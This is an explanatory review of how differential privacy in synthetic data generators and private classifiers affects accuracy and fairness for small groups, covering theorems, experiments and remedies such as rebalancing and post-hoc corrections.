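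With noise of scale b, an empty cell gains b/2 people on average, while a count many times larger than b gains almost nothing. The effect on a group therefore depends on how many cells its members occupy. The table assumes 10,000 people, of whom 500 are women, with each sex spread evenly over its cells. The noise has scale 30, which is the scale for each of 15 tables of counts that share a privacy budget of 0.5.

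| Cells per sex | Women per cell | Women after zeroing | Men after zeroing | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| 20 | 25 | 630 | 9,500 | 6% |
| 200 | 2.5 | 3,260 | 10,120 | 24% |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 30,250 | 35,110 | 46% |

The program converts the inflated counts to probabilities, so only their shares of the total matter. With 2,000 cells per sex, women make up almost half of the synthetic records. Ganev and colleagues attribute PrivBayes's Robin Hood effect to this step. The additional records of women come mostly from noise, so their other attributes are close to random and do little to help a classifier.

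Other ways of avoiding negative counts do not remove the bias. Redrawing the noise until the result is non-negative more than doubles the bias at the same ε. McGlinchey and Mason also prove that no function that turns a Laplace count into a non-negative number can be unbiased for every true count. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) attributes the bias to requiring counts to be non-negative, and finds that requiring them to add up to a fixed total causes none. A survey, *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), adds that the non-negativity requirement makes the spread of the errors differ from one count to another.

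Setting negative counts to zero causes little bias when counts are far above zero. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) found that in demonstration data from the US census, small counties tended to gain people and large counties tended to lose them when the state total was fixed. The paper's alternative method never produced a negative county count in 1,000 runs, so setting negatives to zero had no effect. A cell for older widowed women in one occupation may hold only two people, compared with thousands in a county.

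### How MST and AIM fit their counts

MST and AIM also start from noisy counts, but each fits one model to all of its counts. They measure marginals, which are tables of counts for one or more columns. MST links the columns in a tree and measures the pairs that the tree connects. With 12 columns, it measures 11 of the 66 possible pairs.

At each step, AIM privately selects a combination of columns whose marginal its current model reproduces badly, measures that marginal with noise and refits the model. The fitting procedure searches for a distribution whose marginals are as close as possible to all the noisy measurements, so several measurements can help correct an error in one. Because the fitted probabilities cannot be negative, some bias in small cells remains.

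The tree limits what MST can learn about a minority. Suppose it links race to occupation, occupation to education, and education to income. In the synthetic data, people with the same education then have the same chance of a high income, whatever their race. If the real relationship between education and income differs between black and white people, MST learns an average, which mostly reflects the larger group.

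### Three causes of unequal error

Andrey and colleagues tried to separate the effect of privacy noise from two other causes of error. A generator may be too simple to represent one group's data, and it may have too few records from a group to estimate that group's statistics well. Privacy noise adds to this error and is larger relative to a small group's counts. The researchers tested MST, AIM and PrivBayes, along with GreedyBayes, which is similar to PrivBayes but adds no noise.

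They first drew ten random distributions of six yes-or-no attributes, so that they knew the true answer, and altered each to fit four settings. One attribute split people into group 0 and group 1. In the "complex" settings, one attribute in group 1 depended on three others instead of two. They gave the generators 40,000 records per case.

| Setting | Group 1's share | Result without noise or at ε = 100 |
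|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | Either group could do worse, depending on the distribution |
| Fewer records | 10% | Group 1 did worse with every generator |
| More complex | 50% | Group 1 nearly always did worse with MST, and did worse with the simplest GreedyBayes |
| Both | 10% | These two generators had larger gaps than in the complex setting |

PrivBayes at ε = 100 copied the data almost perfectly, but its small errors still affected the group with fewer records more. AIM without noise treated the groups similarly when they differed only in complexity. When group 1 was both smaller and more complex, its disadvantage was larger than when it was only smaller. The researchers suggest that AIM selected a structure that suited the majority.

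Adding privacy noise affected the generators differently. At ε = 1, AIM produced a gap in the complex setting that it did not produce without noise, probably because the noise made it choose worse marginals. PrivBayes did not show this effect, and noise made no visible difference to MST. AIM also produced worse data at ε = 10 and 100 than at ε = 1, despite the larger privacy budget, because of a rule for ending its search early.

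The table compares generators at ε = 1 on the same census records the team used to compare privacy budgets. The first two columns show the error in pairs of attributes, where 0 is a perfect copy. The others show how many points of AUROC a classifier lost when it trained on synthetic records instead of real ones. The classifier used boosted decision trees, which can learn different patterns for different groups.

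| Generator | Error, white women | Error, black women | Loss, white men | Loss, black men | Loss, white women | Loss, black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 7.2 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| PrivBayes | 5.8 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| AIM | 3.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The synthetic data described black women two to three times less accurately than white women. The differences in classifier performance were much smaller, so an analyst who looked only at the classifier would have missed most of the distortion. With MST, the classifier differences followed sex more than race.

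Noise did not cause all of the gap in error between black men and white men. GreedyBayes uses no noise, and when Andrey and colleagues let each column depend on four others instead of two, its error fell from 15.6 to 10.1 for black men and from 5.7 to 3.3 for white men, which narrowed the gap but left it large.

These data cannot show what happens to very small groups, because the Black minority contained tens of thousands of people. A group of 50 would have far noisier counts and might not affect the choice of marginals at all.

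### Votes, gradients and counts compared

| | Vote noise (PATE-GAN) | Gradient noise (DP-SGD, DP-WGAN) | Count noise (PrivBayes, MST, AIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | The labels from which the student learns | Every update of the network that sees real records | The tables of counts, before the model is complete |
| Other causes of harm to small groups | Thin slices, and a student that sees no real records | Clipping of long gradients | Negative counts set to zero, and models too simple for a group |
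| Group sizes | Large groups usually grow | No consistent direction in tables, but more equal digit counts at strict budgets | Small groups grow with PrivBayes |
| Accuracy by group | Small groups usually lose more, but strict budgets add little to the loss on digits | Rare and difficult groups can lose far more, especially at strict budgets | Small groups usually lose more, and gaps can remain without noise |

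The evidence for vote noise is the least certain, because the code used in the 2022 comparison on tabular data probably had no teacher models. Ganev and colleagues note that the group sizes in DP-WGAN's synthetic data became irregular at ε = 0.1 and below because the model trained for only a few steps before its privacy budget ran out.

Count-based generators have done better than other types in recent benchmarks on tabular data. Andrey and colleagues call MST, PrivBayes and AIM state of the art, citing benchmarks from 2024 and 2025, and Pereira and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset support this. Count-based methods are harder to use for images, because a model has to link hundreds of pixels. Ganev and colleagues left PrivBayes out of their digit tests because each MNIST image has 784 pixels.

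## Whether privacy and fairness must conflict

The larger losses of small groups could come from the training methods, in which case better methods would avoid them, or from differential privacy itself. Theorists have proved results on both sides, and these results differ mainly in their definitions of fairness and their assumptions about how many records each group has.

Nearly all of these theorems are about classifiers, not generators, but the negative ones also apply to PATE-GAN. A classifier trained only on the private synthetic data is differentially private with the same ε and δ, because post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee. Any limit on all classifiers with that guarantee therefore applies to it too. The positive theorems do not carry over, because they assume a particular way of training a classifier on real records.

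### Guaranteed fairness on every data set

*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) argues that privacy and fairness can conflict even when a program knows the whole population. If the program must satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 and always satisfy equal opportunity exactly, its classifier can be no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

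Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found an error in their proof. The argument needed two true positive rates to differ, but both were equal to 1. Agarwal then proved a stronger result by another route, which covers approximate fairness, most common fairness measures and any finite ε. Take a program that decides on loans:

1. Suppose it outputs a classifier h with some positive probability on data set D. Changing one record can lower that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it stays above zero.
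2. Changing records one at a time turns D into any other data set, so h has a positive probability on every data set.
3. The program may output only fair classifiers, so h must be fair on every data set.
4. If h is not constant, it rejects some kind of applicant from one group and accepts some kind from the other. In a population where nearly all the rejected applicants would repay and nearly all the accepted ones would default, h is grossly unfair. So h must be constant.

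The third step treats every positive probability alike, however small. Two files of 10,000 records can differ in all 10,000, so at ε = 1 a classifier that the learner is likely to output on one file may have a probability of about e^(−10,000) on the other. Under Agarwal's theorem, that is still a violation, although no one would ever see it happen. Cummings and colleagues required only approximate fairness with high probability. They proved that a private and accurate learner can meet this weaker requirement, and they gave an efficient algorithm.

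The argument also fails at its first step when δ is positive, because an outcome with probability up to δ may become impossible after one change. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* presents two algorithms of this type that aim for equalised odds, and *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) notes that they do not contradict the impossibility result. The theorem covers classifiers trained on PrivBayes data, where δ = 0, but not PATE-GAN, which normally has δ = 10⁻⁵. Even for PrivBayes, it rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible data set.

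Exact equal opportunity can be costly without any privacy. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, give an example that works out as follows for 160 loan applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, low score | 60 | 27 |
| Group A, high score | 20 | 15 |
| Group B, low score | 40 | 30 |
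| Group B, high score | 40 | 32 |

The most accurate classifier rejects only the first row and classifies 110 people correctly. It accepts all 62 good payers in group B but only 15 of the 42 in group A. To equalise these rates while still rejecting the first row, it would have to reject almost two thirds of group B's good payers, and it would lose far more correct decisions than it gained by rejecting the first row. The best classifier with equal opportunity therefore accepts everyone and classifies 104 people correctly. In cases like this, the fairness requirement makes the classifier useless even without a privacy requirement.

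### Why rare cases need memorising

The second argument for a conflict does not require perfect fairness. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models data as a mixture of many kinds of record, a few common and most rare. A learner often cannot label a rare kind until it has seen an example. If it has seen exactly one, it cannot tell whether that kind makes up about 1/n of the population, where n is the number of records, or far less. Kinds with a frequency of about 1/n matter for accuracy because there are many of them. Since the learner cannot distinguish them from the rarer kinds, it does best by learning the label of every example that is the only one of its kind in the data.

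Feldman calls this memorisation and measures it for a record with attributes x and label y:

memorisation = Pr[h(x) = y, trained with the record] − Pr[h(x) = y, trained without it]

In one calculation, 50,000 records come from 50,000 kinds, and the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only one of their kind. With ten labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these one-off records has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

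Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. Suppose the best guess at a one-off record's label, made without seeing the record, is right with probability p. A private learner trained on that record then labels it correctly with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. With ten equally likely labels and ignoring δ, this bound is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. Above ε = 2.3 it exceeds 100%, so it gives no limit.

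Feldman also worked out how the cost falls on different groups when ε is about 1.8:

| Group | Records | Kinds of record | Best possible error | Extra error from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | at least 1.5 points |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | at least 3.5 points |
| Large but varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | at least 3.1 points |

The third group is as large as the first but loses twice as much, because its records are spread over more kinds. Size alone therefore does not determine the loss, which agrees with the experiments on private classifiers.

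These figures assume that the label of one kind reveals nothing about the others. That is the worst case for a learner, and much tabular data is easier to learn from. If schooling predicts income in roughly the same way for a small group as for everyone else, a classifier can serve the group without memorising anyone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports later information-theoretic support for Feldman's claim but considers it unclear how far the theory extends to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, the formula above understates the accuracy lost to privacy.

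### When accurate private learners fail small groups

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, used a similar model of data to prove a theorem about unfairness, for classifiers and with δ above zero. It has three main conditions:

- The number of rare kinds grows in proportion to the data set, so a typical rare kind never has more than a few records.
- The label of one kind gives no information about the label of another.
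- The learner is accurate on every kind with more than s records, where s is the smaller of (log 2)/ε and log(1/(2δ)), rounded down.

Under these conditions, accuracy on the rare kinds must be lower than overall accuracy, and the lower bound on the gap rises as ε shrinks or as rare kinds become more numerous. The proof uses a lemma that any private learner mislabels a kind with fewer than s records with probability above (1 − p)/3, where p is the probability of the most likely label. If two labels are equally likely, the learner is wrong more than one time in six. With δ = 10⁻⁵, s is 6 at ε = 0.1 but 0 at ε = 1, where the lemma gives no limit.

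Another theorem in the same paper, with a more extreme result, describes private learners with an overall error below 2.5% that do at least 50 percentage points worse on rare kinds. It assumes that the learner never mislabels a kind with two or more records, which is impossible for a private learner. If the learner always labelled a pair of records correctly, changing both labels would always change its answer. At the theorem's settings, differential privacy lets such a change raise an answer's probability from zero to at most about 4%. The theorem with the three conditions above avoids this problem because it allows the learner some errors.

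*How unfair is private learning?* also shows that when ε is so small that the learner fails on common kinds too, the bound on the gap tightens, but only because everyone gets poor predictions. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on law school records, the gap was small at very small ε, where the classifier was poor for everyone. Once the classifier was reasonably accurate, a stricter budget widened the gap. The theory does not predict which rare groups suffer, though. Sanyal and colleagues divided photographs of celebrities into subgroups in two ways that produced similar group sizes, and private training greatly widened the gap for one set of small subgroups but not for the other.

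### How few records are too few

A theorem from 2026 makes it possible to separate what privacy forbids from what a particular method does badly. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) considers two data sets that differ in d records and call for different outputs. With δ = 0, no private program can produce a suitable output on both with probability above

e^(dε) / (e^(dε) + 1)

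The paper is about choosing sites for facilities, but its proof uses only the definition of differential privacy, so the limit also applies to classifiers and generators.

Suppose a group of k people all share the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and only their own records reveal it. For at least one of the two answers, a private program must be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(kε)). The table compares this minimum with the error of a simple learner that Sanyal and colleagues use as an illustration. The learner flips each person's label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) and takes the majority.

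| People in the group | Minimum error, ε = 1 | Minimum error, ε = 0.1 | Simple learner, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 27% | 44% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 36% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 31% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5.7% |

For one person, the simple learner is as accurate as any private program can be. For 100 people, it is wrong 31% of the time, although differential privacy would allow almost perfect accuracy. The gap exists because the learner's method is wasteful. A program that counted the labels first and added noise once would come much closer to the minimum error.

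In practice, a synthetic data set has to reproduce many facts about a group at once, and those facts share one privacy budget, ε. The minimum for each fact therefore depends on its share of ε, so the harm extends to larger groups than the table shows.

### What more data can do

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved a limit on how much harm privacy can do. They compare a classifier trained privately with the best classifier of the same type trained without privacy. For each group, the two differ on common fairness measures by at most an amount proportional to

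√p / (n · ε)

where p is the number of weights in the classifier and n the number of training records. The bound needs a strongly convex loss, such as that of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It also depends on the classifier's margin, meaning how far the score for the right label lies ahead of the next best one. A group with many borderline members gets a weaker guarantee, in line with Tran and colleagues' theory of noisy votes.

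At ε = 1, the calculated bound on the difference was about 10 percentage points for a model trained on 182,339 photographs of celebrities and under 0.3 points for one trained on 1.5 million census records. The bound was informative from about 100,000 records upwards. In tests with 100 private models per setting, the actual differences were smaller than the bound but shrank similarly as the data grew.

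This is consistent with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues. In their model, new data brings new rare kinds, so a typical rare kind has only a few records however large the dataset grows. Mangold and colleagues keep the classifier's size fixed, so the privacy noise matters less as records are added. If their classifier had a separate weight for every rare kind, its margins would shrink as each kind's share fell, and the bound would stop improving.

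The bound limits only how much privacy can change a classifier's fairness, so a classifier that satisfies it may still be unfair. It also means that a private classifier cannot be much fairer than its non-private counterpart. With ten times as many records, the bound falls to a tenth but sampling error falls only to about a third, so in large data sets the shortage of examples from a small group can matter more than the noise added for privacy.

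The best experimental evidence that the gap need not widen comes from medical images. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, took a network trained on 14 million public photographs and continued its training with DP-SGD on two sets of chest X-rays:

| X-ray set | Images | AUROC, no privacy | AUROC, ε = 8 | AUROC, ε = 1 |
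|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

They then compared the AUROC of subgroups defined by age, sex and race with that of all patients, averaging over 20 training runs. At ε = 8, the gaps between subgroups and all patients were not systematically larger for the private models than for the non-private ones. Results varied more for smaller subgroups, but the average difference stayed near zero.

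The pre-training images had no privacy protection, and a hospital with a table of patients may have no comparable public data. Berrada and colleagues also found the same pattern in models trained from scratch on smaller data sets, so pre-training may not be essential. They caution that a subgroup may need a minimum size. By the formula above, a budget of ε = 8 also allows a single record to strongly affect the output.

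When a program limits each person's contribution, as clipping does, collecting more records does not recover all the accuracy lost to privacy, according to earlier work cited in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020).

### What small groups lose without privacy

Removing the privacy guarantee would improve predictions for a rare patient, but it would also make it easier to tell that the patient was in the training data. Suppose an attacker concludes that Anna's record was in the data whenever the model labels it correctly. The attacker's rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false alarms is exactly Feldman's memorisation value. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that memorises a one-off record labels it correctly every time when the record is in the data and 10% of the time when it is not.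 If the record was equally likely to be in or out of the data, the attacker would be correct 95% of the time. In Feldman's example with 50,000 records, about one person in six would be exposed to this attack. For someone with a common type of record, the attack would reveal almost nothing, because the model would get the label right anyway.

In *Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, attacks on real generators likewise exposed outliers far more than random records. The paper compares unusual records with ordinary ones, so its results do not measure how much more exposed a given minority is than the majority.

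Correcting unfairness can itself increase privacy risk. *On the privacy risks of algorithmic fairness* tested this with membership inference attacks on models trained under fairness constraints. Mangold and colleagues cite it as evidence that enforcing fairness can leak more information about the disadvantaged group. A plausible reason is that the model has to fit that group's few records more closely.

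Differential privacy puts the same upper limit on everyone's risk, which for this attacker is 73% at ε = 1. At a loose privacy budget, people with unusual combinations of attributes may still be worse off in practice. Berrada and colleagues calculate that ε = 8 prevents an attacker from reliably identifying who was in the data as long as at least 18 equally likely candidates remain. An attacker can more easily narrow the candidates to fewer than 18 when the person has unusual attributes.

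### Impossible, expensive or solvable

Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes privacy, usefulness and fairness as a three-way trade-off. The severity of the trade-off for a group of k people depends largely on k · ε.

A private program cannot give accurate results for a group of k people when k · ε is around 1 or less. For a group of 25 at ε = 0.01, the strictest budget in the tabular experiments of Ganev and colleagues, it would get a yes-or-no fact about the group wrong at least 44% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the minimum error rate is 8%.

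Differential privacy also limits how often a generator can reproduce a rare diagnosis if it never produces diagnoses absent from the real data. If five patients share a diagnosis, removing all five must reduce its probability of appearing to zero, so at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it can appear in at most 0.09% of synthetic files. The limit rises to 13% for ten patients, and there is no limit for 13 or more. A curator can avoid this limit by publishing a fixed list of diagnoses and letting the generator produce any of them, but some synthetic patients will then have diseases that nobody in the real data had.

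PATE-GAN's recorded failures mostly lie far outside this range. The card data contains 492 frauds, so k · ε is 492 at ε = 1. The digit 8 had 500 images, so k · ε is 250 at ε = 0.5. None of the theorems prevents a private generator from keeping groups of that size. PATE-GAN loses them because of its design, and a different design could avoid this, although reproducing a small group in detail would still use more of the privacy budget than reproducing a large one.

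More records solve the problem for a group that grows with the data, provided the method can use them. PATE-GAN with one teacher per 1,000 records gains less than a noisy count would, because each teacher still trains on the same number of fraud cases. More data also cannot help the last few people in the tail, because a larger file contains new combinations of age, illness and occupation that only one person has.

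## Ways to narrow the gap under a fixed privacy budget

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap without raising ε by rebalancing the records before training, changing the generator, and correcting the classifiers that people train on the synthetic data. Some of these methods are meant to reproduce small groups as accurately as large ones. Others deliberately remove a link that exists in the real data, such as the one between sex and income. Almost no one has tested these methods on PATE-GAN.

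### Balancing the records before training

Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, compared four private generators on Adult, COMPAS and ACS Income, a newer census extract. The generators were MST; MWEM, an early method that works from noisy query answers; DP-CTGAN; and PATE-CTGAN, which uses PATE-GAN's voting scheme. The team combined all but MST with a private classifier because GANs proved very sensitive to their settings. They ran each generator ten times at each whole-number ε from 1 to 8, trained a logistic regression on each output and tested it on real records.

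MST reproduced the share of the smallest group almost exactly, and its classifiers were about as fair and accurate as those trained on real data. The other three generators often shrank the smallest group, and on average their classifiers had larger gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. On ACS Income, these gaps were nearly twice as large as with real data. The privacy budget made little difference, since results varied more between runs at the same ε than between different values of ε.

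The remedy was to balance the training data across the four combinations of sex and outcome. The program randomly discards records from the three larger groups until all four are the same size. With this step, the originally smallest group's share of the synthetic data moved close to a quarter, the gaps shrank, and accuracy hardly changed.

Undersampling has drawbacks that accuracy scores do not measure. The smallest group by sex and income in Adult is high-earning women, with about 1,770 records, so a balanced dataset keeps only about one record in seven. The synthetic data also no longer describes the population. Half of the women and half of the men in it are high earners, so an economist would find no income gap between them.

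The third drawback is weaker privacy. Suppose Anna is one of the high-earning women. If she leaves the data, the smallest combination shrinks by one, and the program discards one more record from each of the other three. Her departure changes the training data by four records instead of one, so a generator with a budget of ε may guarantee her only 4ε. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not account for this.

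Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, proved a similar result for a filter that drops records until two groups have equal rates of each outcome. If private training follows the filter, the privacy guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε, and at ε = 1, δ grows about 15-fold. If the filter allows a small gap between the groups' rates, the guarantee weakens to 3ε. They propose calibrating the filter on public data to avoid this loss of privacy.

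A curator without public data could instead use a small part of the budget to estimate the four sizes with noise, then keep each record independently with a probability based on those estimates. Anna's departure would then affect only her own record.

### A separate model for each group

Andrey and colleagues split the data by group and fit one generator to each part, which is how they obtained the results for separate AIM models. The procedure works with any private generator:

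1. The program counts the members of each group and adds Laplace noise, using 1% of ε.
2. It trains a separate generator on each group's records with the remaining 99%.
3. It draws the size of each synthetic group at random according to the noisy shares, and samples that many records from the group's generator.

The procedure uses no extra privacy budget because each person belongs to exactly one group and so affects only one generator. Every generator can therefore use the full 99% of ε, and the counts use the remaining 1%. The list of groups must be fixed in advance, since a list taken from the data would reveal that someone belongs to a rare group.

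At ε = 1, the counts have a typical error of 141. That is under 1% of the number of black men or black women in the census data that Andrey and colleagues used, but it would exceed the count of a very small group.

Separate models can fit each group better, but each model must learn shared patterns, such as the link between age and retirement, from less data. The table shows how many points of AUROC a classifier lost when trained on synthetic census records instead of real ones.

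| Generator | ε | White men, shared model | White men, separate models | Black men, shared model | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| AIM | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| PrivBayes | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| PrivBayes | 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| MST | 1 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 16.7 |
| MST | 10 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 15.9 |

With AIM, separate models helped both groups at ε = 10 and hurt both at ε = 1. With MST, they doubled the loss for black men at both budgets. At ε = 10, the separate MST models produced worse training data for black men even though they halved the error in pairs of attributes for that group, from 16.1 to 7.8. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models missed some information that the classifier needed and the shared model had kept.

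### Changing what the teachers see, or which votes count

*PFGuard* (Kim, Roh and colleagues, 2024) proposes the remedy closest to PATE-GAN's design. It starts from the observation that standard fairness and privacy methods can undo each other. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data and a curator wants it to count as much as everyone else combined. The usual method, reweighting, multiplies each member's gradient by 50 to raise the group's share from 1% to 50%. If DP-SGD reweights after clipping gradients to length C, a member's gradient can reach length 50C, and noise scaled to C no longer hides it. If it reweights before clipping, the clipping removes most of the extra weight. A larger C would preserve the weights but require more noise for everyone.

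PFGuard applies the fairness step to the teachers instead. It splits the records into separate slices, each with the same mix of groups as the whole data set. Each teacher trains on balanced batches from its own slice. For each batch, PFGuard draws a set of records, then redraws a smaller set from it, giving members of rare groups a proportionally higher chance of selection. The generator receives only the teachers' noisy combined output. A rare record may appear in many batches, but they all go to one teacher, so the privacy guarantee does not change.

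PFGuard requires a group label for each person and is designed to produce groups of equal size, so its output does not preserve the groups' proportions in the real data. Kim and colleagues developed it for images, but argue that it can extend existing generators that use teacher models, including PATE-GAN.

FairPATE, the method of Yaghini and colleagues, adds a fairness check to the voting step of the 2018 version of PATE, which already skips close votes. The check withholds any answer that would push the parity difference between groups above a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 5 points and FairPATE has answered "yes" for 20 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men. Another "yes" for a man would raise the men's rate to 25.7% and the difference to 5.7 points, so FairPATE withholds it.

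Tightening FairPATE's limit on the gap leaves more questions unanswered. On photographs of faces at ε = 3, it could answer 84% of questions with a limit of 5 points and 89% with a limit of 10, and the looser limit also raised accuracy by 1.5%. Yaghini and colleagues argue that officials or the public, not engineers, should choose between such settings. FairPATE and the soft-label remedy that Tran and colleagues proposed for PATE both train classifiers, not generators.

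### Generators that remove a link

*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) studies generators that can leave out a chosen path from a protected attribute, such as sex, to an outcome, such as income. The idea comes from DECAF, a GAN without differential privacy that generates each column from a few "parent" columns in a causal graph. To cut the link from sex to occupation, the generator produces occupation as usual, but uses a randomly drawn sex in place of the person's own for that step.

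Count-based generators have no such causal graph, so when they select pairs of columns to measure, the team's program skips any pair that would complete a forbidden path. PreFair, an earlier method, did this only for MST. The check relies only on the list of protected attributes and the pairs already selected, never the data, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

The curator can cut every path from sex to income, or keep those that run through attributes the curator considers legitimate, such as education. Golob and colleagues tried both with ten generators on Adult and COMPAS, in 2,640 runs. The table gives averages for Adult, where the private generators used ε = 10. The parity difference shown is the largest among the protected attributes.

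| Generators | Paths cut | Parity difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based (MST, PrivBayes, PrivSyn) | None | 0.210 | 0.794 |
| | All but legitimate ones | 0.125 | 0.737 |
| | All | 0.103 | 0.640 |
| Causal GANs | None | 0.164 | 0.770 |
| | All but legitimate ones | 0.036 | 0.612 |
| | All | 0.018 | 0.535 |

The GANs appear fairest where their classifiers are nearly useless. Golob and colleagues measured this effect in a larger study of 11 data sets. They scrambled the outcomes in the synthetic data until the classifier's AUROC fell by as much as it had after the cut. With a diffusion model, another type of neural generator, scrambling alone narrowed the gap by 96% as much as cutting every path, and by 75% as much as the milder cut. Most of the apparent gain in fairness therefore came from a worse classifier.

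The privacy budget had little effect on parity in these tests. After the milder cut, the average parity difference was between 0.09 and 0.13 at ε = 1, 10 and 1,000. Parity does not measure whether a small group lost more accuracy than a large one, so this result does not contradict the evidence that strict budgets hurt small groups.

Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, went further and tried to remove every link between sex and the other columns. Their generator, FLIP, uses a network that compresses each record into a list of numbers and then reconstructs it, and a diffusion model that produces new lists. They first train the compression network for quality, then continue training with an added term that pushes its internal activity to show the same patterns for men and women. This term uses a normalised version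 of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that is zero when two sets of variables are unrelated. Rényi differential privacy is a way of adding up privacy losses that converts to the usual ε and δ.

FLIP also trains on batches with equal numbers of each group. If a group makes up 10% of the data, FLIP has to draw each member nine times as often as anyone else, and each draw adds to that person's privacy loss. Hyrup and colleagues therefore give each group its own noise level relative to the length at which FLIP clips gradients. Since all gradients in a batch share the same noise, this means clipping the rare group's gradients to a shorter length. Under the approximate bound in their paper, the shorter clipping cancels the effect of the more frequent draws, because a person drawn nine times as often can have only a ninth of the influence each time. Balanced batches cannot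 give members of a small group more influence than others at the same ε when noise is added directly to their gradients.

The team tested FLIP on Adult, a Dutch census and census data from Alabama and Utah. They measured how often a classifier failed to guess a person's sex from the other columns, and how well another classifier predicted the usual outcome. At ε = 3, relative to real data:

| Generator | Error in guessing sex | AUROC for the usual outcome |
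|---|---|---|
| FLIP | +68% | −10% |
| PreFair | +26% | −16% |

FLIP can produce impossible records, such as male wives, because it weakens true links along with unfair ones. In medical data, it could produce female patients with prostate cancer. Hyrup and colleagues also found that privacy noise made the fairness step less effective, so a stricter budget may require a stronger fairness adjustment, which would reduce quality more.

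### Correcting the classifier afterwards

The last option is to leave the synthetic data unchanged and correct how people use it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight standard corrections on data from AIM at 12 values of ε between 0.05 and 20, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Their four data sets were Adult, COMPAS, ACS Income for Utah, and an artificial set with built-in bias. They trained three types of classifier and evaluated each on real records.

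Three corrections worked most reliably:

- **Reweighing** gives each training record a weight, so that sex and outcome look unrelated. In Adult, a high-earning woman would count about 2.2 times and a high-earning man about 0.8 times.
- **Reject option** changes predictions that were close to the cut-off, in favour of the disadvantaged group.
- **Equalised odds adjustment** changes some predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to bring the groups' true and false positive rates together.

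Reweighing mostly reduced the parity difference and caused a moderate loss of accuracy. Reject option classification and equalised odds adjustment reduced both the parity and equal opportunity differences, and usually gave the best balance between fairness and accuracy. On the artificial data, however, reject option classification lowered performance by between a few and somewhat more than ten percentage points, and equalised odds adjustment typically lowered it more. Methods that build a fairness constraint into training kept more accuracy but reduced the disparities less.

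Across 20,998 pairs of classifiers, with and without a correction, the average change in the size of each gap was:

| Gap between groups | Average change | Pairs in which it shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −11.9 points | 73% |
| Parity difference | −8.8 points | 74% |
| Accuracy gap | +2.0 points | 40% |

The corrections narrowed the gaps they targeted but more often than not widened the accuracy gap. An adjustment can equalise two groups by making predictions worse for the better-served one.

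Golob and colleagues later ran the same benchmark with MST instead of AIM and added their own cuts. The table shows the parity difference that remained at ε = 10.

| Remedy | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Reweighing | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Reject option | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Equalised odds adjustment | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Cutting all but legitimate paths | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Cutting all paths | 0.006 | 0.148 |

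Reweighing slightly widened the gap on Adult. Almost none of these classifiers was more accurate than always predicting the most common label, so the comparison is weak evidence of how remedies would affect a useful classifier.

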